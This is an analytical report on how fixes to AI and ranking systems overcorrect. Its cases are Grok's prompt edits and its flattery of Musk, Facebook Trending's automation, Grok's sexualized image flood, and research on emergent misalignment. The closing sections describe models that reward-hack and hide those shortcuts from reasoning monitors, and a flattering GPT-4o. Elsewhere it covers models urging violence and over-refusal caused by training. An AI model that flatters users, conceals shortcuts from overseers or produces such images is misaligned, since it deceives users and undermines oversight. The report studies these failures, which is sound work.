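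xAI responded with a line requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. (A separate edit stopped Grok from searching the web for its own surname, which had been turning up "MechaHitler".) In this case there is no sign of a complaint from Musk. The company said what had gone wrong, published the new wording and gave a reason for it, which is more than it had done for the edit of July 6.

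### What the New York Times found when it reran the prompts

By early September 2025, the New York Times had measured how the edits changed Grok's political answers. Its reporters connected to Grok directly, gave it the published prompts from different dates, and compared its answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method.

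The reporters analyzed thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). They used only 41 questions and a handful of prompts, so they must have asked each question many times. This repetition matters because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so one answer per prompt could easily mislead.

The July 6 edit changed Grok's answer to the question that had annoyed Musk. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". The research that NPR and The Decoder mention suggests that the right has been more violent. Whatever caused the praise of Hitler, the July 6 edit was an overcorrection because it replaced the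 answer that Musk had objected to with a false one.

Over all 41 questions, the prompts moved Grok's answers back and forth. The answers had been drifting right since May. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the Hitler posts moved them sharply left. xAI reversed this within days. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the statistics site FlowingData.

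Of the 41 answers, more than half (at least 21) moved right and a third (about 14) moved left, so at most about six stayed the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer that moved did so by one step on a left-to-right scale. Then 21 steps right and 14 steps left make a net shift of seven steps to the right, or about a sixth of a step per question. The average alone would show only a slight shift to the right, although 35 of the 41 answers had changed.

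The edits were inconsistent even within a subject. Grok's answers on social issues mostly moved left, but its answer on the number of genders moved sharply right. On July 8 it said the number was "potentially infinite", and by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

Another exchange from that summer shows how well a prompt edit can work when judged by one answer. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it said "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked the answer and said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns. This is the clearest case of his influence in 2025 because he publicly named the fault and set the deadline himself, although the report doesn't identify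 the edit that changed the answer.

The edits quickly changed the answers Musk had complained about, but they also changed dozens he had not mentioned, some in a direction he presumably disliked. An instruction such as "be politically incorrect" doesn't specify a subject, so engineers can't know how the model will apply it to abortion or taxes until they test it. The Times's 41 questions would have made a reasonable evaluation suite for the July 6 edit.

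The test can't show what happened on July 8, because the reporters' version of Grok had no threads from other people to react to. And if xAI changed the model as well as the prompt, replaying old prompts on a later model would only roughly reproduce Grok's earlier behavior. But the reporters also tried the version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompts caused most of the slant.

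### The praise of Musk in November

In November 2025 Grok's public replies began to flatter Musk absurdly. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* gives examples in which Grok called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that Grok also said he would have been "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". Many of the more embarrassing posts soon disappeared.

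Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to trick a chatbot into saying something its makers don't want. He had given much the same explanation in July, and it probably explains some of the posts, since users were competing to get the silliest comparison. But The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* found that many of the questions were open-ended, and Engadget noted that Musk didn't explain how straightforward questions could be adversarial.

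None of these reports mentions a complaint or an order that came before the flattery. The flattery could have come from an instruction not to insult Musk that went too far, from training on posts by his admirers, or from Grok's tendency to base its opinions on Musk's, which xAI had tried to remove in July. Musk blamed the questions, so his explanation does not help to choose among these causes.

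## Has this happened at other companies and in other products?

Musk controlled both Twitter and xAI, so the overcorrections there might only reflect how he runs companies. Facebook's trouble with its list of trending news in 2016 is a good test of that idea because Facebook had a different chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its most powerful critic was a senator, who could not give its engineers orders. Grok's image tool, which filled X with sexualized pictures in January 2026, is a different kind of test because Musk was in charge again, but xAI loosened its rules over many months instead of rushing out a patch overnight.

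### Facebook dismisses its news editors

Facebook introduced the list, called Trending, in 2014. According to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, an algorithm picked out unusually popular topics, an editor checked them, and a second algorithm showed the approved topics to the users most likely to care about them.

On May 9, 2016, the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by several former Facebook workers that the company routinely kept conservative news off the list and inserted other stories that weren't really trending. The next day Senator John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees internet companies, wrote to Zuckerberg. His questions appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*. He asked who approved the topics and whether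 the editors had manipulated them, and he requested a list of every story they had removed or inserted since January 2014, with a deadline of May 24. His questions did not include a request to get rid of the editors.

Facebook investigated the claims and found "no evidence of systematic bias", but it changed the system anyway. Because Facebook was investigating itself, the finding doesn't settle whether the former workers were right. In *Search FYI*, its August 26 announcement, the company said it would no longer need people to write topic descriptions and that its team would make fewer decisions about individual topics. It said it had always hoped to automate the list to cover more topics and countries, but was doing so "sooner given the feedback we got from the Facebook community".

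The company dismissed its editorial contractors the same day. According to Quartz's *After replacing human editors with an algorithm*, the 19 curators and 7 copy editors had an hour to hand in their phones and computers. Engineers took over the checking under much weaker rules.

The editors had been told to verify each topic independently, for example by looking for it in Google News. They could also reject the article the algorithm had paired with a topic if the article was biased or clickbait. The engineers did not vet the articles, and they had to accept any topic with at least three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts.

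Suppose three websites copy an invented story from one another. An editor who searches elsewhere and finds no reputable outlet reporting it turns it down, but an engineer applying the new rule has to let it through because there are three recent articles.

Something like this happened within two days. On Sunday, August 28, a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly reached the list. The story had more than 200,000 likes. Facebook removed it early the next morning and explained that the topic had met the conditions for acceptance because enough relevant articles covered it.

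The Washington Post then checked the list on four accounts during working hours from August 31 to September 22. It caught eight false stories, five of them "indisputably fake" and the other three "profoundly inaccurate", or about one every two working days. One of the fakes credited the new iPhone with magical powers and came from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. Another story claimed that a controlled demolition had brought down the World Trade Center. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article* reported that Facebook removed that topic as a "temporary step". But less than a week later, the list carried a satirical story about the Buffalo Bills football team.

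The audit probably missed some hoaxes, because Facebook showed different topics to different users and the reporters didn't check at night or on weekends. More seriously, nobody had run the same audit while the editors were still there, so we can't compare the results from before and after the change. The editors may have let some false stories through too.

Even so, the rule change was very likely to blame. Facebook said the Kelly story had passed the new test, which did not include checking whether a story was true. A former member of the Trending team told the Post that the problem was "beyond predictable" for anyone who had spent time with the product and not just its code.

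Facebook also could have foreseen the problem, because its Signal product showed popular topics both before and after editors approved them. The Post described the unapproved list as a sea of place names, sports teams and conspiracies. Anyone comparing the two lists in July could have seen what the editors were keeping out.

The Ringer's *Sometimes, the bots can’t fix it* (August 30, 2016) argued that Facebook could have improved its team or hired fact-checkers. Facebook had instead responded to a complaint about editorial choices by removing those choices.

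### Facebook's partial repair and the senator's role

In January 2017, five months after the change, Facebook altered the algorithm instead of bringing the editors back. A single widely shared article could previously make a topic trend. Cathcart (2017), in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, wrote that the system would now consider how many publishers were posting articles about the same topic and how much attention those articles received as a group. Cathcart, a vice president at the company, expected this to help against hoaxes.

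The new rule roughly automated the editors' practice of looking for a story in other outlets. It was weaker because counting publishers doesn't separate newspapers from hoax sites, as an editor can, unless the company also decides which publishers to trust. Facebook also began to show everyone in a region the same topics, which would have made an audit like the Post's easier because one account would be enough to see what the whole region saw.

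Facebook admitted that complaints hastened the change, which is unusually good evidence that they did. Thune's role is less certain, because Facebook credited its "community" and had faced a wave of public accusations as well as his letter. His request for a list of every removed or inserted story may still have mattered. A company that must account for each decision its editors make has a reason to want them to make fewer, and Facebook named this reduction as an advantage of the new system. This is an inference from motive, though, and Facebook may have had other motives. Ingram (2016), in *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem*, suggested that dismissing the editors also suited a company that kept insisting it was not in the media business.

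The change was an overcorrection no matter which critic influenced it most. With the editors gone, nobody could accuse them of burying conservative news, but the list now promoted hoaxes to users of all political views. It was hardly a hotfix, though, because the new system came three and a half months after Gizmodo's report and Facebook had wanted to automate the list anyway.

### Musk's complaint about Grok's image tool

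In *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold cites a person with knowledge of xAI who said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" in Grok. The same person said he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator, at a meeting in the weeks before the flood of images. Around that time, three senior people working on safety and the model's behavior announced they were leaving.

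A complaint like his can be reasonable. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can build a check that looks for children in an image and makes the AI more cautious. But such checks slow the system down, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

xAI had been loosening its rules since well before that meeting. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They found that Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular after he left his government job in May 2025, and that he championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would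 not learn to produce it. By summer the company had changed that policy. One person who worked with the image generator estimated that Grok was complying with about 90 percent of requests to "undress" someone.

So Grok would already make these pictures when asked. In December 2025 xAI built its editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear publicly under the original post.

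X's existing defenses were poorly suited to this. The company usually found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, which would not include a picture that Grok had just made. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. But the teams had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and two people said the teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

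### How many images did Grok make?

On December 31 Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. For the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok published on X before and after that date in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

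Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. They examined different days and used different definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Who counted | Images from | Number examined | What they looked for | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | December 25 to January 1 | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images of people |
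| The New York Times | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of all images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% of all images |

The Times's share works out to at least 1.8 million images of women, and the Center's to about 3 million of women, men and children. The Center counted ordinary swimwear as revealing clothing, which may explain part of the gap. The Times sorted its images with two AI models and checked a selection by hand.

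The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, or about one in 200, which scales up to roughly 23,000 over the full period. Even if the researchers classified every image correctly, chance alone could put an estimate based on only 101 cases off by about a fifth in either direction, so the low end of the range is more than 18,000.

Musk's publicity probably accounts for much of the fourteenfold rise. Grok's permissive rules allowed the images, but users could already make them in late December, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of any change to those rules. Gold cites research suggesting that creators of adult content may have started the trend by asking for pictures of themselves. Many more people joined in after Musk's post.

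### The limits xAI imposed afterward

xAI tightened the rules in stages, while governments in several countries opened investigations and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. On January 8 it restricted image-making on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Virginia's attorney general, who later sued, argued that the restriction on its own "simply made that generation profitable".

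The following week, the public bot began refusing many requests from subscribers as well, Gold (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*. X announced that it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also announced blocks that would apply only where such images are illegal. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

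These limits had large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app still produced explicit images, according to PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still use the app to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

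The critics had complained mostly about bikini images on X, and xAI handled those best. Engineers who judge a patch by whether the complaint goes away can correct too much or too little. xAI's January patch did too little because it addressed the specific complaint more than the underlying harm.

### What the states allege

On December 1, 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed an 83-page lawsuit against Musk and several of his companies. The central allegation is that Grok generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of New Mexicans despite repeated warnings about its safeguards (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that the warnings came from employees, testers and users, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state wants penalties of $5,000 for each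 willful violation of its consumer law and wants the defendants to give up their profits.

No court has ruled on these claims. The state's press release doesn't give dates for the warnings. If they came in November, the company knew the danger when it released the tool on X. Warnings in January would show only that it was slow to react.

Virginia and Oregon had sued a week earlier. KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. If the quotation is accurate, it is fairly direct evidence of a permissive policy. Much of the rest of the two complaints comes from investigative journalism, so the complaints otherwise add little independent support to the reports by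 Gold and by Siddiqui and colleagues.

xAI, which has since been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Musk had said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. He also said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts could sometimes produce unexpected results. He had blamed users for Grok's text replies in much the same way. The explanation is weaker here, because plain requests to put a woman in a bikini worked for weeks.

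### Is a looser policy an overcorrection?

The image tool is a borderline case. It fits the pattern in that Musk, the owner, complained that Grok blocked too much, the company relaxed its controls, and the result went much too far, even by his own standard. He said in January that, with adult settings on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". That rule would have excluded the pictures that caused the outcry, which showed real people, some of them children. If the company had wanted only what Musk described, it could have allowed such images of invented adults and kept a strict block on editing photographs of real people.

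However, nobody has identified a particular change that engineers made because of Musk's complaint at the meeting. xAI had been relaxing its rules for more than half a year, apparently as a business strategy. An overcorrection also normally has an unintended side effect, whereas staff had warned of this one. Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If that is right, the company chose to take the risk, and calling the result an overcorrection would understate its responsibility.

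There is good evidence that Musk wanted fewer restrictions. Besides Gold's source, two former employees spoke to The Verge, and one said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, told the Washington Post that he would show her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and unapologetic. She had reasons to be hostile, since she was in a custody dispute with him at the time and Grok had made degrading images of her. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in another lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

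The evidence that the complaint at the meeting led to the flood is much weaker. It rests on timing and on one anonymous source, who did not say that Musk ordered anyone to remove a specific safeguard. Messages between Musk and the engineers in December could settle the question, and the lawsuits may make them public.

### How the cases compare

The Facebook case shows that this kind of overcorrection can happen without Musk, or even an owner who gives orders. It doesn't show how common such overcorrections are. Outsiders can easily see hoaxes on a public list and sexual images on X, but a bank or an insurer could overcorrect its software for years without a reporter noticing. Journalists also don't write about the complaints that engineers handled well.

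Facebook, Twitter and xAI each weakened a check because someone powerful disliked some of its results. Facebook dropped independent verification, Twitter let Musk's posts past its filters, and xAI relaxed its limits on sexual images. Weakening a check reliably ends complaints about it, but also lets through whatever the check was correctly stopping.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook's editors reject 30 topics in a day, 28 because they are false or trivial and 2 out of political bias. If the company dismisses the editors, all 30 topics return. If a second editor reviews the rejections instead, the company can restore only the 2 rejected out of bias. Review is slower and leaves the company open to further accusations of bias, so it is less attractive to anyone who mainly wants the complaint to stop.

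Twitter's engineers worked through one night, whereas Facebook had three and a half months and xAI had more than half a year. A tight deadline makes mistakes more likely, but they clearly happen without one too. Facebook had time to compare Signal's two lists, and xAI had time to listen to X's safety teams.

Facebook and xAI also had different reasons to reverse course. Facebook gained nothing obvious from hoaxes about Megyn Kelly, yet it took five months to change how topics qualified for the list. By then it had dismissed the people who knew how to run the old process. xAI could restore its limits more easily but had less incentive. Daily downloads of the Grok app from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December. Musk celebrated the app's rise in the rankings while the criticism was still growing.

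## Why can a small change to a model have large side effects?

Engineers can cause large side effects without a leader rushing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described a change that caused unexpected damage, and as far as outsiders know, none of these failures began with a leader's complaint. OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes had passed the usual tests before release. The three companies' accounts therefore help separate the technical causes of side effects from any effects of pressure.

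The basic cause is that a learned system has no separate part for each behavior. In an online shop's ordinary software, an engineer can usually change the lines that calculate shipping costs without affecting anything else. In a chatbot, the same numbers that produce its tendency to agree with people also help produce its answers about tax and its soup recipes.

### How fixing one input can spoil the result

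In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up the problem of side effects as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They applied the rule to a model's input data, its training settings and the way engineers select its examples.

Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times from distances supplied by a map service, and the service has always reported distances 20 percent too short. It reports a 10-kilometer trip, which takes 30 minutes, as 8 kilometers. The firm's model learns from past trips to allow 3.75 minutes per reported kilometer, so its predictions are right. Then somebody complains about the distances and the map service corrects them. Because the model still allows 3.75 minutes per kilometer, it now predicts 37.5 minutes for the same trip, and all its other predictions are also 25 percent too long.

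A quick patch can make this worse. If engineers add a rule that takes a fifth off every prediction, the 37.5-minute prediction drops back to 30. Months later, a colleague retrains the model on the corrected distances, and it learns the true figure of 3 minutes per kilometer. It now predicts 30 minutes, the forgotten rule takes off a fifth, and the firm tells customers their parcels will arrive in 24. Sculley and colleagues warned that stacking corrections like this can reach a point where improving any one part makes the whole system worse.

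Old code and instructions that engineers leave in place can also cause trouble. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. According to xAI, retired instructions caused a similar problem in Grok in July 2025.

*Hidden Technical Debt* draws on Google's experience and doesn't measure how often small changes have large side effects. Its slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is an exaggeration, since engineers change these systems constantly and most changes do little harm. But the paper does explain why engineers can't tell whether a change is harmless from its size alone.

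### What one line in a prompt can do

Editing a system prompt can have large side effects, although it looks safer than training because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model reads the whole prompt in every conversation, including many that the person adding a line never thought about. Ezell and colleagues note that a faulty system prompt can therefore cause entire classes of incidents.

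Anthropic's limit on message length in April 2026 is a well-documented example. The company was about to release a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Engineers added a line to Claude Code's prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and its final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. (A tool call is a step in which the model does something, such as opening a file or running a program.)

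According to Anthropic, several weeks of internal testing found no regressions before the line went out with the new model. Engineers found the 3 percent drop only when they investigated users' complaints and ran ablations on a broader set of tests. It affected both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, so a word limit was likely to remove something useful along with the padding. The wording may have made this worse, because the exception for tasks that needed more detail applied to final responses but not to the 25-word limit on text between steps, where the model was doing its work. The line also applied to two older models, although engineers had written it while preparing for the new one.

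Weeks of testing may have missed the drop because the first set of tests didn't include the kind of task that suffered, or because of chance. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of passing each of 200 programming tasks. Even if nobody changes anything, the difference between its scores on two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 2,000 tasks, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 points, and the same drop would usually be visible. Anthropic did not publish the size of either set, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

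The company also wrote that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Faults caused by a combination of lines are harder to find because there are many combinations to test. A prompt of 20 lines contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Removing one line at a time takes only 20 tests, but it can identify only one of two lines that cause a fault together, as in the example of Grok's old and new instructions.

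### When several changes overlap

The length limit was the last of three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring. The other two show how a fix can affect more than the problem it was meant to solve.

In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It had found in tests that the model was only slightly less intelligent on medium and much faster on most tasks. The change was a response to a complaint about occasional very long waits, but it also reduced reasoning on ordinary tasks. Anthropic added notices and a selector so that people could switch back, but most stayed on medium, so the default in practice determined how much reasoning most users got.

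The change of March 26 was meant to save computing work when users resumed an old session, but a bug made it add work instead. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of the conversation it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at every turn. That copy is gone after an hour without activity, so the engineers wanted to shorten the text at that point by deleting the model's old reasoning. Because of the bug, the deletions kept happening. They kept altering the text, so the stored copy no longer matched and the system had to process more of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits faster.

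Two unrelated changes then made the bug harder to find. A change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues also made it hard to reproduce.

The three changes affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a vague, uneven decline, which the engineers at first couldn't distinguish from the usual complaints. This is a reason to be wary of a burst of quick edits like xAI's in July 2025. Even if every edit is sensible, engineers who make several in a week will struggle to work out which one caused a new fault.

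### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's tests

The same difficulty arose in training OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. It had prepared several changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested on its own, and OpenAI combined them into one model.

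The changed model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The likely cause lies in the ratings that guide training. These combine several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery too.

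Changes that are harmless separately can have large side effects together. In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. The main signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 6. OpenAI is considering two new signals, each of which gives the candid reply 5 points and the flattering one 9.

| Signals used in training | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
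|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Main signal (80%) and either new signal (20%) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Main signal (60%) and both new signals (20% each) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

When engineers test either new signal alone, the candid reply still scores higher, but when they add both, the flattering reply leads by 0.4 points. Over many rounds of training, even this small lead can change how the model usually answers.

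OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one whose cause wasn't obvious even to the developer. For example, OpenAI suspected that memory made the flattery worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become more useful. The chief executive who asked the shopping assistant about headphones a second time relied on a similar test.

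Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. The company gave more weight to favorable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

Feedback can also overshoot in the opposite direction. Ezell and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse too much. Many harmless questions resemble harmful ones, and the reward doesn't define exactly where refusals should stop.

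### Can narrow training change a model's whole manner?

The clearest experiments on how a change to a model can spread unexpectedly come from fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people then asked the model about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

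Betley's team asked the model eight main questions and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well it fitted human values, and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The coherence requirement excludes nonsense answers. Bad training can also cause those, but they are a different problem from a clear answer in favor of violence.

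Eight questions make a small test, so Domingues and colleagues built one with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of harmful or otherwise unsuitable examples. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no broad misalignment, which is strong evidence that the content of the answers caused the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself.

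The researchers also found that models with nearly the same overall score could behave badly in very different ways. Earlier research they cite found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice recommended harmful things. An engineer who watches only the overall score could replace one fault with another without noticing. However, the researchers trained each model only once on each training set, so some differences between individual models may be due to chance.

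### Can engineers predict where the damage will appear?

Engineers can, to some extent, predict side effects before they fine-tune a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 questions that real people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question and compared this with its average activity on the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how harmful its answers were.

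The closer a question was to the training examples in this internal sense, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning (−1 would be a perfect relationship), compared with −0.07 before. So the misalignment spreads widely but unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports uneven effects that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict.

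This gives engineers a sensible place to start testing, but "close" refers to the model's internal activity, which may not match a person's idea of related subjects. For instance, Li and colleagues changed the format of training data while keeping its content the same, rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. This cut the misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

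Other seemingly trivial details can matter as much. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this quick recovery came from a difference in response lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They concluded that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work had suggested.

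There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but no reliable estimate of how often this happens in real products. Most companies don't train a chatbot only on insecure code. Researchers also still disagree about the explanation. Some think that training strengthens a malicious character already latent in the model, others point to the intent that the examples imply, and others to the training process itself. According to Domingues and colleagues, each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

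### Does this apply to prompt edits?

These experiments don't directly explain what happened to Grok after a prompt edit, because a prompt edit only adds text for the model to read and does not train it.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on four models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and gave another version a system prompt telling it to be evil. The fine-tuned models' answers averaged 28 out of 100 for harm, and the prompted models' answers averaged 50.

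The harm also spread differently in the fine-tuned and prompted models. In all four fine-tuned models, it fell with distance from the training examples, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.86. The prompted models showed no consistent pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. This makes sense because an instruction about manner isn't tied to any set of examples, so the model can apply it to whatever the user brings up.

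The result fits the New York Times's finding that Grok's "politically incorrect" line and other edits shifted its answers to dozens of political questions. The experiment shows that a prompt can change a model's behavior across many subjects, but it is only weak evidence that a mild instruction will, since an order to be evil is much blunter than anything in Grok's published prompt.

Li and colleagues also found that small changes to a user's question can affect how a model behaves. They added a few random fragments of text to the end of Betley's eight questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged, and collected 30 answers to each version. In four fine-tuned models, the average spread in scores between versions was 52 to 74 points out of 100. Models without this harmful training presumably vary less, but an engineer who checks a fix with only one wording of one question may happen to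 choose a wording that makes the model look unusually good or bad.

### How a correction can hide a fault

A complaint is usually about something visible, such as a sentence a chatbot wrote. Engineers can remove the visible part without fixing its cause, and in training they can do this by accident.

Models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high rating without doing the task, as when a program detects its tests and prints the expected answers. Developers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model planning a shortcut often mentions it there. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

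Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

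To see what this does to someone monitoring the model, suppose it takes 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26 percent rise, 126 at the end. At the start 11 are silent and 89 are mentioned. At the end 46 are silent and 80 are mentioned. A monitor that counts only the shortcuts the model mentions would report an improvement of about 10 percent, while the real number had gone up by a quarter and the silent ones had roughly quadrupled. (This is approximate, because the 26 percent refers to features of the solutions and not to a count of shortcuts.)

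In a similar Google run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The affected run was small and not part of any model Google released, so it shows that such a penalty can have this effect, but not that users encountered the problem. The result also agrees with 2025 research, cited by Ezell and colleagues, in which penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking could lead it to hide what it was doing.

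A penalty can lead a model to write misleading reasoning even if nobody aims the penalty at dishonesty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point during training. Models trained with the penalty showed less broad misalignment than those trained without it, but they learned to take shortcuts while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. An engineer who measured only broad misalignment would have chosen the penalty and gotten the misleading reasoning as a side effect.

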